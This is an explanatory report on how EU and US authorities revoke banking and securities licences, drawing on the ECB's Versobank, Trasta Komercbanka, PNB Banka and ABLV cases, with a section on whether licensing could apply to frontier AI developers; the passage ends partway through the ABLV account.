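# Licence revocation in banking and securities, and whether it could work for AI developers

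## What a licence is and what it means to revoke one

A licence is a legal permission to carry on an activity that the law otherwise forbids. Statutes also call it an authorisation, a charter or a registration. A public authority revokes a licence when it permanently ends it against the holder's will; EU law calls this withdrawal of authorisation. An authority can also suspend a licence, or one of the activities under it, and later lift the suspension. In banking and securities, the authority that grants licences usually also examines the holders and can punish them. Such an authority is called a supervisor, and it can in effect end a firm's business by revoking its licence. Some lawmakers and researchers now want public authorities to have a comparable power over the companies that build the most capable AI models.

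### Why some firms need permission first

Most companies, such as furniture makers and consultancies, start trading without anyone's approval. They have to obey the law on safety, tax and contracts, and an authority may step in if they do not. EU law makes trading without prior approval the default for services. Article 9 of *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Services Directive, lets a member state require prior authorisation only if the scheme does not discriminate, an overriding public interest justifies it, and no milder measure would suffice, in particular because a later inspection "would take place too late to be genuinely effective".

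Article 2 of that directive, in the text on EUR-Lex, exempts banking, securities and investment funds, and separate laws govern entry to those trades. The test about timing still explains well why those laws are stricter. A depositor hands over money in return for a promise of repayment but cannot inspect the bank's loans, and the money has gone by the time an inspector discovers that the bank cannot pay.

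Taking deposits is forbidden by default. *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states to prohibit anyone other than a credit institution, the EU term for a bank, from taking deposits from the public. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), an international benchmark for national supervisors, also reserve deposit-taking for licensed banks. They restrict the use of the word "bank" in company and domain names and call for a public list of licence holders.

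Similar reasoning applies to fund managers and broker-dealers. A fund manager invests pooled money for people who do not pick the investments themselves. A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account, often holds its customers' cash and shares. Either could lose or steal the assets well before an inspector noticed. EU law generally requires fund managers to be authorised. In the US, most broker-dealers must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the SEC's oversight.

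Under the Basel principles, the authority that licenses a bank examines its owners, the skill and integrity of its directors and senior managers, its business plan, its internal controls and its capital. The criteria for granting a licence must also be consistent with those for continuing supervision. A bank that no longer meets them has therefore lost the basis on which it received its licence, so revocation is more than a punishment.

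### How revocation differs from fines, lapses and insolvency

A fine takes money from a firm but leaves its licence intact. A suspension stops the firm's business but leaves it a chance to resume. A ban on an individual removes that person from the industry, while the firm continues under other managers. Voluntary exits are harder to distinguish from revocation, because EU law uses the same act, withdrawal of authorisation, for both.

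Article 18 of Directive 2013/36/EU, as quoted in an EU Court of Justice judgment on the legal database lagen.nu, lists the only cases in which an authority may withdraw a bank's licence. These include cases of fault or weakness, where the bank obtained the licence through false statements, no longer meets the conditions for it, breaches capital requirements, or can no longer be relied on to meet its obligations to creditors. An authority may also withdraw a licence without any wrongdoing if the bank has not used it within 12 months, has expressly renounced it, or ceased business more than six months ago. In these cases, member states may instead provide that the licence lapses automatically by law, without an authority having to assess the bank's conduct.

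RCB Bank in Cyprus gave up its licence voluntarily rather than having it revoked. According to the Cyprus Mail's *European Central Bank withdraws RCB's banking licence* (2022), the bank announced in March 2022 that it would phase out its banking operations. The European Central Bank (ECB), which decides on the licences of all euro-area banks, approved the sale of some of RCB's loans to another bank and appointed a temporary administrator. RCB could take no new deposits and make no new loans. It returned all its deposits, and the ECB withdrew the licence in December, after the business had ended. The word "voluntary" needs some qualification, because the administrator monitored the bank's liquidity and capital throughout.

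Insolvency is also different from revocation. A firm is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts or owes more than it owns, while revocation withdraws its permission to do licensed business. Either can happen without the other. A solvent bank can lose its licence for serious breaches of the law, and an insolvent bank may keep its licence for a while as officials look for a buyer. The two often happen together, partly because a bank that may no longer hold deposits has to repay them, whatever the state of its accounts. This process is called a wind-down, the orderly ending of a firm's business with customers paid out or moved elsewhere.

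Two official steps are close to this boundary. In the EU, authorities can find a bank "failing or likely to fail", which means it cannot, or soon will not, meet its obligations or licence conditions. In the US, a closed bank goes into receivership, in which an official receiver, usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), takes it over and sells it or winds it up.

### The ladder of measures

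Supervisors rarely start by revoking a licence. The Basel principles call for early action and a broad range of measures, which usually increase in severity, as in the example below.

| Measure | What the supervisor does | What the bank may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Raises a fault with the managers or the board and asks for a remedy | All its business |
| Order | Requires specific corrections in writing and checks progress | All its business, while it makes the corrections |
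| Fine | Imposes a financial penalty on the bank or on individuals | All its business |
| Limit on business | Forbids certain activities, acquisitions, payouts to shareholders or further growth | Whatever the limit leaves open |
| Removal of managers | Replaces managers or directors, or bars them from banking | All its business, under new leadership |
| Revocation | Ends the licence | Only what the wind-down requires |

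Supervisors usually follow this sequence, but they don't have to. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects the response to match the gravity of the situation, and a supervisor must be able to correct and punish at the same time. *Sanctions* (Machado, 2025) describes the ECB's escalation framework, in which a penalty can be imposed alone or alongside other measures. Machado, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, also acknowledges that European supervisors used their sanctioning powers cautiously from the start.

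Fines under European banking supervision are modest for an industry of this size. They came to €27.9 million in 2024, and the largest was €10.4 million. Nearly half of the penalties that year resulted from proceedings against individuals. In 2025 the ECB and the national supervisors conducted 370 sanctioning proceedings and completed 66% of them within the year.

An ordinary fine punishes a past breach, and a bank may prefer to pay it and carry on. The ECB can impose a periodic penalty payment on a bank that is still defying a decision. According to ECB slides (2025), this can be up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of infringement, for at most six months. If the bank still refuses to comply after that, the supervisor needs a stronger measure.

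### Why a rarely used sanction may still matter

The usual theoretical defence of such a ladder is responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* developed into a general account of how to combine persuasion with punishment. The argument starts from firms' mixed motives. Braithwaite writes in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, while some obey only when it pays. A regulator that relies on persuasion alone invites the calculating firms to exploit it, but one that relies mainly on punishment loses the goodwill of the others and spends its budget on litigation.

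Braithwaite draws on a model by the political scientist John Scholz, who treated regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both sides do well by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. The firm wants low regulatory costs and the regulator wants compliance. A good strategy for the regulator in many such games is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, then punishing it, then forgiving it as soon as it complies again.

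Braithwaite replaced the single punishment with an enforcement pyramid. Regulators mostly use persuasion, which forms the base. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, a shutdown or suspended licence, and finally revocation. A firm that resists at one level can expect the next, so it has reason to settle early. On this view, the threat of revocation encourages firms to comply even when it isn't used, and removing it would weaken persuasion.

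The early evidence was suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies identified a cluster that Braithwaite calls "Benign Big Guns". They included the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal, which could revoke licences. The core agencies in the cluster hardly ever used these powers or prosecuted anyone. Braithwaite concedes that the data could not show whether they achieved their goals better than other agencies. The same pattern would appear if they were too timid to confront the industries they oversaw.

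Later work has not settled the point for bank licences. On a web page that shares the book's title, Braithwaite lists newer studies, including a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, as evidence that responsive regulation works. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects the "benign big gun" idea as a general theory of regulating social action. But its counterevidence comes from research on armed and nonviolent resistance to regimes, which is only distantly relevant to bank supervision.

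The standard objection to revocation is that a sanction too severe to use deters nobody. Braithwaite accepts this for agencies whose only effective power is to withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that it is politically impossible and morally unacceptable for all but extraordinary offences, and the firms know this. Closing a bank is harder still, because it also hurts depositors and borrowers who did nothing wrong, and larger banks have more of them.

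Braithwaite recommends many sanctions of increasing severity, so that the regulator always has a proportionate next step. This works for ordinary breaches but less well at the severe end, because a firm that is sure its supervisor will never revoke its licence can treat the harshest measure actually in use as the maximum and decide whether it can tolerate it. The threat of revocation therefore has to be believable for the particular firm, and this probably depends heavily on the firm's size. The ECB has revoked the licences of small lenders, such as Trasta Komercbanka in Latvia and Versobank in Estonia.

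### Frontier developers and the law today

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that the United States has five to ten of them, and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. New York law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California uses the same thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan think computing power is a poor trigger for regulation, because OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.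 They would regulate the company, as financial law does, and identify it by a measure such as its annual spending on AI research.

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the US requires a licence to train or release an AI model. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models and gives the European Commission powers over models on the market, but it does not require approval before release.

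US federal policy expressly avoids licensing. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

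It is hard to judge how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. That label would fit if refusing to take part had serious consequences, but a permission is not a licence if a developer can lawfully do without it.

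The government has also acted against an AI model when there was no licence to revoke. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Congress may go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft Senate bill that would create a power to block releases.

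The states have mostly chosen disclosure. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York comes closest to requiring a licence. From 1 January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the oversight office's costs.

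The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the section gives the office no power to reject or cancel it, so the requirement is not a licence, although it sounds like one. The Services Directive defines an authorisation scheme as one in which a provider must obtain a formal or implied decision from an authority. A New York developer files its statement and proceeds without such a decision, so the office has nothing to revoke. The office can charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, or at most $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

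### Five questions for each case

The authority that knows a firm best may not be the one that decides whether to revoke its licence. In Croatia, the national central bank can propose a withdrawal and the licensed bank can request one, but the ECB makes the decision, according to the Croatian National Bank's *Withdrawal of licence* (2023).

Laws differ in the grounds they allow for revoking a licence. A closed list, such as Article 18, lets a firm foresee when it could lose its licence and gives a court specific grounds to check the decision against. A broad ground, such as national security, allows faster action but makes revocation harder to predict.

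Revocation does not have to stop a bank's business immediately. Under *Article L511-15 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*, as translated by French Business Law, withdrawal takes effect only after a period that the authority sets. Until then, the bank remains under supervision and may carry on only restricted business.

RCB's depositors got their money back before the licence ended, but customers of a firm that closes suddenly may have to wait for an insurer, a liquidator or a court before they get theirs.

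A mistaken revocation can be harder to undo than a mistaken fine. EU judges can review the ECB's enforcement decisions and adjust the amount of a penalty, so a bank can recover money it should not have paid. But a bank that wins its case years after losing its licence may no longer have the depositors or staff it needs to reopen.

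## Versobank and Trasta Komercbanka: how the ECB withdraws a bank's licence and what courts can correct

The ECB withdrew the licence of Versobank, a small bank in Tallinn, in March 2018, mainly because the bank had failed for years to control the risk of money laundering. Trasta Komercbanka, a small Latvian bank licensed since 1991, lost its licence in March 2016 for a longer list of faults. Both banks challenged the ECB in court and lost, though Trasta's case did not end until May 2025. The judges had to examine the ECB's procedure step by step, so the two cases document it in unusual detail. They also show roughly how much a court can do for a bank that has already closed.

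### From inspection to withdrawal

Challenges to ECB decisions go first to the EU's General Court. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The final judgment on Versobank, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C‑803/21 P* (2023), sets out the history.

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks and leaves most of the supervision of smaller ones, which EU law calls less significant institutions, to national authorities. Estonia's financial authority, Finantsinspektsioon, supervised Versobank and also enforced the rules against money laundering. Its inspectors found recurring breaches from 2015 onwards. The bank's safeguards and its arrangements for overseeing them were too weak for the risks of its business. After several notices, Finantsinspektsioon issued a binding order in August 2016 requiring the bank to fix the faults immediately.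 Six months later it told the bank that it had still not fully complied. An inspection in September 2017 found serious breaches similar to the earlier ones.

The supervisor also declared Versobank failing or likely to fail. Such a finding can lead to resolution, in which the authorities restructure a failing bank instead of leaving it to ordinary insolvency law. Resolution has to be in the public interest, and in February 2018 the Estonian authority, which was also responsible for resolution, decided that resolving Versobank was not. The ECB received the proposal to withdraw the licence the next day.

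The ECB's Supervisory Board, which prepares its supervisory decisions, approved a draft decision on 6 March. The bank commented on 14 March, the ECB withdrew the licence on 26 March, and an Estonian court opened liquidation proceedings on 27 March. The formal withdrawal took less than seven weeks, after the supervisor had spent more than two years trying to make Versobank fix its controls.

### Who proposes and who decides

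Versobank argued that the ECB could not withdraw a licence over money laundering, because EU law leaves the enforcement of anti-money-laundering rules to the member states. The Court of Justice agreed that member states enforce those rules, but held that the ECB could still withdraw the licence. Regulation 1024/2013, which made the ECB a banking supervisor, gives it the exclusive power to grant and withdraw bank licences in the participating countries, whatever the size of the bank. The national authority establishes the breaches, and the ECB judges whether they justify withdrawal. Article 18 of the directive refers to national authorities withdrawing licences, but for banks under the ECB, the Court reads this as a power to propose withdrawal.

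The procedure usually starts when the national authority sends the ECB a draft decision with supporting documents, after coordinating with the authority responsible for resolution. The ECB can also act on its own initiative, but it must first consult the national authority and give it enough time to decide on remedies, including resolution.

The national authorities can also delay a withdrawal by objecting if they think it would disrupt a resolution or endanger financial stability. The ECB must then wait for a period that both sides agree on, but it can go ahead if it finds, in a reasoned decision, that the national authorities have not taken the action needed to keep the system stable. This safeguard matters most for a bank whose sudden closure would harm others. It did not help Versobank, because the Estonian authority had already ruled out resolution.

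Before deciding, the ECB must consider its own assessment of the facts, any draft from the national authority, the views of the national authorities it consulted and the bank's comments. It may reject the national authority's proposal. The inspectors who know the bank therefore do not make the final decision, which may protect the bank from a hostile local supervisor. But the ECB relies heavily on the file it receives. Trasta complained that the ECB had merely repeated the Latvian supervisor's findings. The General Court of the European Union rejected this complaint in *Case T‑698/16* (2022) because the ECB had drawn its own conclusions from those findings, even though it had taken the supervisory history and the breaches from the Latvian file.

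### How closed the list of grounds is

The ECB can withdraw a licence only on the grounds listed in Article 18. For Versobank it relied mainly on point (f), which refers to the breaches listed in Article 67 of the same directive. These include poor governance arrangements and serious breaches of national rules against money laundering.

The ECB found that the bank lacked the governance arrangements the supervisor required, had no effective system against money laundering despite three inspections on the subject, and had not carried out the order of August 2016 in time or in full. It also found that the bank had given the supervisor false information about its business in Latvia.

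EU banks can open branches in other member states, but they must first notify their home supervisor, a procedure known as passporting. Versobank had provided financial services in Latvia since October 2013 without doing so. In February 2016 it told the Estonian supervisor that it had closed its Latvian establishment, which was still operating. The General Court found that Latvian customers, and foreign customers recruited in Latvia, had produced 66% of the bank's service income between November 2013 and August 2016. The bank replied that it had settled the matter with the Latvian authority, but the court held that a settlement could prevent future penalties without making the past conduct lawful.

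This finding also brought in point (e) of Article 18, which covers other cases in which national law provides for withdrawal. Each member state can therefore add its own grounds to the list. Trasta warned that a supervisor whose stated aim was "restoring legality" could close a bank for breaking COVID rules or building regulations. The General Court answered that Article 18 is exhaustive and does not include those grounds, but that answer holds only as long as no national law adds them.

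The courts never ruled on one of Versobank's better arguments. Article 67 refers to a bank that "is found liable" for a serious breach of the money-laundering rules. Versobank argued that this required a final court ruling, whereas the ECB had relied on inspection reports. The Court of Justice refused to consider the point because the bank had not raised it in the lower court.

It was also unclear whether the ECB could still withdraw a bank's licence after the bank had been declared failing or likely to fail. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU General Court confirms ECB's decision to withdraw the authorisation* (2022) explains that the General Court treated the declaration as a preparatory step towards resolution. The ECB must refrain from withdrawing the licence only if the authorities decide to resolve the bank. In 2021 the European Commission proposed making the declaration itself a ground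 for withdrawal where resolution is not in the public interest.

### What the bank may say before the decision

A bank has the right to comment in writing on the facts, objections and legal grounds before the ECB decides against it. It can also read the ECB's file, except for confidential material. These rights apply to the ECB's stage of the procedure. Trasta objected that the Latvian supervisor had not heard it before sending the proposal to the ECB. The General Court held that the rules do not require this.

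A bank can have very little time to comment. Versobank challenged a rule that, by its account, allowed only three working days. The General Court rejected the challenge as too late, and the appeal failed because it did not identify any error in that ruling. Neither court therefore decided whether three days is long enough for a bank to respond. Trasta had somewhat more opportunity, because the ECB invited it to comment on two drafts and considered additional information it submitted late.

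EU judges will not annul a decision for a procedural mistake unless the outcome might have been different without it. The bank need only show that a different outcome cannot be ruled out entirely, but even that is hard in practice for a bank with a long record of breaches. Versobank offered no evidence on this point, and the Court dismissed its complaints about the internal review partly for that reason.

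### Why the ECB decided twice

The ECB withdrew Versobank's licence on 26 March 2018. On 17 July, it replaced that decision with an identical one, as normally happens at the end of an internal review.

The addressee of an ECB supervisory decision, or anyone it directly and individually concerns, can ask the Administrative Board of Review to examine it. The board checks whether the decision complies with Regulation 1024/2013 in procedure and substance, and gives an opinion within two months. The opinion does not bind the ECB, but the Supervisory Board takes it into account and drafts a new decision that repeals the original, amends it or replaces it with an identical one. The ECB's Governing Council then has up to ten working days to object.

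Ukrselhosprom PCF, a Ukrainian company that held about 85% of Versobank, asked for a review in April. The board judged its complaints unfounded and recommended an identical decision. A request for review does not suspend the withdrawal unless the Governing Council orders a suspension, and Versobank had been in liquidation for more than three months when the second decision arrived. Trasta had asked the ECB to delay the withdrawal of its licence by one month. The ECB refused, and the withdrawal took effect at 11 p.m. on the day the ECB notified the bank.

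The replacement raised a legal question that took years to settle. Versobank had sued over the March decision and again over the July one. The General Court held that the July decision had cancelled the March decision retroactively, which left nothing to decide in the first lawsuit. A&O Shearman therefore advised banks to challenge the decision that follows a review.

The Court of Justice has since rejected the reasoning behind that advice. It did so on 12 December 2024 in *Case C‑181/22 P*, which concerned Nemea Bank, an online bank in Malta, and applied that ruling to Trasta in *Case C‑90/23 P* (2025). Only annulment by a court removes a decision as if it had never existed. When the ECB repeals a decision, the repeal applies only to the future, so Trasta's licence ended under the decision of March 2016, and the July decision merely continued that effect.

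A bank now has more reason to challenge both decisions, since the earlier one governs the weeks in which it closed. The ruling also leaves unclear what would happen to a bank that won its review. The General Court had reasoned that if the ECB reversed a withdrawal after a review, the reversal had to take effect from the date of the original withdrawal, because the bank would otherwise need a new licence. The Court of Justice has rejected retroactive effect, but in cases where the review confirmed the withdrawal.

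### Whether something milder would have worked

The ECB, like every EU institution, has to act proportionately. A measure must suit its aim, it must be the least onerous of the suitable options, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. Trasta therefore concluded that the ECB could withdraw a licence only as a last resort, when nothing else could fix a bank's faults.

The General Court disagreed, because Article 18 does not require the ECB to try other measures before withdrawing a licence. Whether the ECB may withdraw it depends on the nature of the breaches. A bank can still argue that a milder measure would have achieved the same aim. Trasta had a weak case for this, because the Latvian supervisor had already tried warnings, fines, limits on its operations and a request to replace a board member. The bank still had too little capital, exceeded the limits on large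 loans to single customers and had inadequate controls against money laundering.

Trasta's strongest evidence was a decision of 22 January 2016 in which the Latvian supervisor found that withdrawing the licence would be disproportionate and that the shareholders should have a chance to fix the problems. Two weeks later the supervisor proposed withdrawal. Trasta said that only the supervisor's leadership had changed since the decision, and that Latvia wanted to make an example of the bank after international criticism of the country's record on money laundering.

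The judges found no evidence of a political motive. They noted that the supervisor had also warned in its January decision that the facts already justified withdrawal, and that it would ask for withdrawal if the shareholders did not act effectively. The bank could not show that it had taken any measure since then, and it admitted that it could change its business model only over the long term. The ECB was in any case free to reach its own view. Two weeks is a short time to find new capital, but the supervisor had asked for that capital repeatedly before January, which makes the decision look fairer.

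Versobank offered to liquidate voluntarily, which would also have ended its licence. The ECB acknowledged that Estonian law allowed this but refused. It said that a voluntary liquidation would have obscured the reasons for the proposal to withdraw the licence and made the breaches look less serious than they were. The liquidation would also have rested on a different article of Estonian law.

This is an unusual argument about proportionality, because the bank would have closed either way. By refusing, the ECB gained a public finding of fault. That has some value, because letting offenders surrender their licences just before they are withdrawn weakens the deterrent for other banks. The General Court accepted the refusal, but the Court of Justice did not examine the reasoning because it found the bank's objection too vague. The point therefore has less authority than the final result suggests.

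The bank also proposed a sale to new investors. It produced no documents showing that any investor had committed to buy, and its business plan left unclear whether the strategy would change. The ECB gave the bank extra time, but it never provided this information. The ECB's refusal of this proposal is easier to defend, because a supervisor can't assess a sale without details of the buyers' commitment and plans.

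The courts apply a limited standard of review. Judges ask whether the ECB made a manifest error of assessment, meaning one that is plain to see, not whether they would have made the same choice. A bank can therefore lose even if a milder measure might have worked, as long as the ECB could reasonably think it would not.

### Who can sue for a bank that has closed

Trasta had a more basic problem than the merits of its case, because its old board lost control of the lawsuit. Eleven days after the withdrawal, a court in Riga opened liquidation proceedings at the request of the Latvian supervisor, which had also proposed the withdrawal. The court appointed a liquidator, who took over the management's powers. According to *Challenging a bank's license withdrawal by the ECB*, the liquidator then dismissed the lawyer whom the old board had hired to challenge the ECB.

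In September 2017 the General Court held that the lawyer no longer had authority to act for the bank, but it allowed the shareholders to sue. The ECB, the European Commission, the bank and its shareholders all appealed, and on 5 November 2019 the Court of Justice reversed both holdings. *Legal Standing in Annulment Actions for the Withdrawal of the Banking License* notes that this was the Court's first decision on whether a bank or its shareholders may challenge an ECB withdrawal.

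The Court let the bank sue through the lawyer its former management had appointed. A company has a right to an effective remedy against a decision that leads to its liquidation. That right could be useless in practice if only the liquidator could bring the case, since liquidators have little reason to contest the decision that led to their appointment.

The Court held that Trasta's shareholders could not challenge the withdrawal themselves. EU law allows people to challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually, and the Court found that the withdrawal did not directly concern the shareholders. They tried again in their challenge to the second decision, arguing that the liquidation had taken away their power to make the company sue. The General Court dismissed this in 2022, relying on the earlier ruling. That ruling also allowed the bank's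 old board to sue on its behalf, which gives the owners less need of a lawsuit of their own but leaves them dependent on the board being willing to sue and having the money to do so.

The ECB's own review board had been more willing to hear shareholders. In 2018 it accepted a request for review from Versobank's main shareholder, on the ground that the withdrawal concerned the shareholder directly and individually. Versobank itself had not requested the review, so the courts later did not allow it to complain that the board had violated the shareholder's rights.

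Trasta won on standing, but the courts took three and a half years to decide who could challenge the first decision. That lawsuit then ended without a ruling on the withdrawal, because the ECB had replaced the decision in the meantime. The lawsuit against the replacement lasted until 22 May 2025, more than nine years after the bank had lost its licence. The bank's lawyer told the Court of Justice that by then the company had ceased to exist and had no staff or resources.

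### A right to sue without access to the files

The case of PNB Banka, another Latvian lender, tested how useful the right to sue is in practice. In August 2019 the ECB found the bank failing or likely to fail, and in September a court in Riga declared it insolvent and transferred the bank's powers to an insolvency administrator. The ECB sent the administrator its draft decision to withdraw the licence. The Trasta ruling came a few days later, and the ECB then also invited comments from the old board's lawyer.

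According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C‑102/23 P* (2025), the lawyer then asked the ECB to instruct the administrator to give him access to the bank's premises, information, staff and money. The ECB said it had no power to do so, but it extended his deadline and let him see its supervisory file. It withdrew the licence in February 2020.

PNB argued that such decisions have "structural immunity" from review if a bank cannot pay for its defence or consult its own records. The General Court noted that PNB did not claim to have taken the administrator to court in Latvia. PNB replied that under Latvian law only the administrator could represent it. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. It found the general complaint too imprecise to rule on. It also found that the specific complaint could not change the result, because PNB had not contested the conclusion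 that the ECB had respected PNB's rights.

A board can sue in the bank's name, but EU judges have still not required anyone to give it the resources it needs to argue the case well. According to Versobank's appeal, its former chief executive had worked on the case in his spare time and at his own expense, without access to the bank. The Court dismissed that complaint as well, because the bank had not raised it earlier. Several of these appeals were so badly argued that the judges could not identify the errors they alleged. Weak cases may partly explain this, but one would also expect poor arguments from litigants without an office or files.

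Pilatus Bank, a Maltese lender, raised similar problems. It lost its licence in 2018 after US prosecutors charged its owner with evading sanctions on Iran. The Court of Justice paused PNB's appeal until it had ruled on two appeals by Pilatus, which it did on 8 February 2024. The Court then asked PNB's lawyer, more than four years after the Trasta ruling, to prove that he still had authority to represent the closed bank.

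The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has dealt with the same question in a case against Bulgaria. The country's central bank withdrew the licence of Korporativna Targovska Banka in 2014, before the ECB had any role in supervising Bulgarian banks. A declaration of insolvency and a winding-up order followed almost automatically. The Bulgarian courts did not let the bank's former managers contest the withdrawal, and the officials who had replaced them had no interest in doing so.

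In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights held that Bulgaria had violated the bank's right of access to a court and its right to property. The Court of Justice had prevented such a violation in Trasta's case by letting the old board sue, whereas the Strasbourg court could only rule on one that had already happened. Its judgment did not reopen the bank. It also declared the complaints of the bank's largest shareholder inadmissible.

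### Whether any bank has won

The EU courts do not appear to have annulled any ECB withdrawal on its merits. Trasta, Versobank and PNB all lost at both levels. In June 2022, the General Court also upheld the withdrawal of Austrian bank AAB's licence (Agence Europe, *EU General Court confirms withdrawal of AAB Bank's authorisation*). It found no manifest error in the ECB's view that the bank had broken anti-money-laundering rules for several years. The General Court had upheld Versobank's withdrawal on partly the same ground in October 2021, although the article describes the AAB ruling as the first on such a ground.

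On 4 June 2025, the Latvian lender Baltic International Bank lost its challenge to the ECB's withdrawal of its licence. MLex's *Baltic International Bank loses EU court appeal over banking license withdrawal* (2025) quotes the General Court's finding that the bank "remains unable to demonstrate that the ECB made mistakes" of the kind that would undermine the withdrawal. The bank has appealed the ruling, according to MLex's *Baltic International Bank appeals EU court ruling on ECB license withdrawal*.

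This record has two possible explanations, and the judgments offer some support for both. The ECB may choose its cases well, since it has mostly acted against small banks with long, well-documented histories of breaches. Or it may be almost impossible to beat in court, because judges review its decisions deferentially and a bank in liquidation is in a weak position to challenge them. Trasta did not dispute the breaches on which the ECB relied, which suggests that its case was poor. But many of the rulings were based on defects in how the banks presented their arguments, so they are weak evidence of whether the withdrawals were right.

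The courts have corrected errors of law, mostly in other courts' rulings. The Court of Justice allowed closed banks to challenge their closure in court in 2019, and in 2024 it clarified the effect of a second decision. In Trasta's final appeal, it agreed that the General Court had misread the rules on retroactive effect but dismissed the appeal because other reasons were enough to support the result.

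An annulment is unlikely to restore a bank that has been liquidated, so compensation may be more useful by then. MLex's *Nemea Bank's dispute with European Central Bank over license withdrawal published* (2025) reports that Nemea Bank has asked the General Court to hold the ECB liable for damage caused by the withdrawal of its licence.

### How rare forced withdrawal is

Nearly all the licences that end each year in the banks under the ECB's supervision end without a fight. The ECB (2026) publishes the number of procedures that national authorities and banks bring to it, covering large and small banks alike:

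| Year | Licence withdrawals | Lapsed licences | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 52 | 29 |
| 2022 | 22 | 64 | 30 |
| 2023 | 10 | 61 | 25 |
| 2024 | 9 | 29 | 15 |
| 2025 | 11 | 42 | 14 |

The figures count notifications rather than closures in that year. Lapses, which need no formal ECB decision, are listed separately and outnumbered withdrawals by more than three to one over the five years.

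National authorities initiated only two of the 11 withdrawals notified in 2025, one in Germany and one in Austria, both involving less significant institutions. One bank had become insolvent. The other had seriously breached anti-money-laundering rules and governance requirements, and was also in court insolvency proceedings.

The ECB gives no reasons for the other nine. Most were probably requested by the banks themselves. When a bank gives up its licence, as RCB Bank did in 2022, the national authority sends the ECB a draft decision just as it would for a bank at fault, and both cases appear under the same heading in the statistics. A bank can also make such a request after a merger leaves its group with a licence it no longer needs.

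The ECB seldom withdraws a bank's licence against its will, even when the bank is in trouble. In 2025 national authorities notified the ECB of 11 cases of deteriorating finances at less significant institutions, and 14 crisis groups of ECB and national officials monitored such banks. No bank under the ECB's direct supervision was found to be failing or likely to fail.

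## ABLV Bank: a bank that closed before its licence was withdrawn

ABLV Bank was Latvia's third-largest lender. The ECB withdrew its licence on 11 July 2018, but by then its customers had been unable to make payments from their accounts for almost five months. The trouble began with a notice from the US Treasury, which has no power over European bank licences and had only proposed a rule for American banks.

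### The American notice

ABLV started in 1993 as a regional bank in the town of Aizkraukle. By September 2017 it had deposits of €2.67 billion and assets of €3.63 billion, according to the European Central Bank's *ECB determined ABLV Bank was failing or likely to fail* (2018). Its clients were mostly companies from outside the EU. The ECB supervised the bank directly, while the Latvian supervisor, the Financial and Capital Market Commission, enforced the anti-money-laundering rules. The commission fined ABLV more than €3 million in May 2016. An inspection in 2017 followed allegations that the bank had circumvented sanctions against North Korea, and the commission settled the matter that November without a fine or other penalty.

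Less than three months later, on 13 February 2018, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) announced that it considered ABLV a bank "of primary money laundering concern". It acted under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury make such a finding about a foreign bank if it has reasonable grounds. The Treasury can then impose any of five special measures, as FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2024) explains. The first four require US financial institutions to keep extra records and report more information. The fifth prohibits or restricts correspondent accounts, which US banks hold for foreign banks to carry their dollar payments. All five measures bind US institutions, and none affects the foreign bank's licence.

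FinCEN proposed a ban under the fifth measure. It alleged that customers used ABLV to launder money, evade sanctions and hide the proceeds of corruption, and that some had links to North Korea's purchases or exports of ballistic missiles. US banks had already closed their direct accounts for ABLV, but many still processed its payments through other banks. According to the European Central Bank's *'Failing or Likely to Fail' Assessment of ABLV Bank, AS* (2018), the ban would have stopped these indirect payments too.

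FinCEN never finalized the rule, but ABLV lost the ability to pay in dollars within days, probably because the intermediary banks saw no reason to wait for it. A bank that keeps handling payments for a publicly named suspect puts its own dollar business at risk.

### Ten days in February

Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. After the notice, ABLV could make only limited use of many of the securities it could normally have sold or pledged for cash. It asked the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, for €480 million in emergency loans and received €297 million in instalments.

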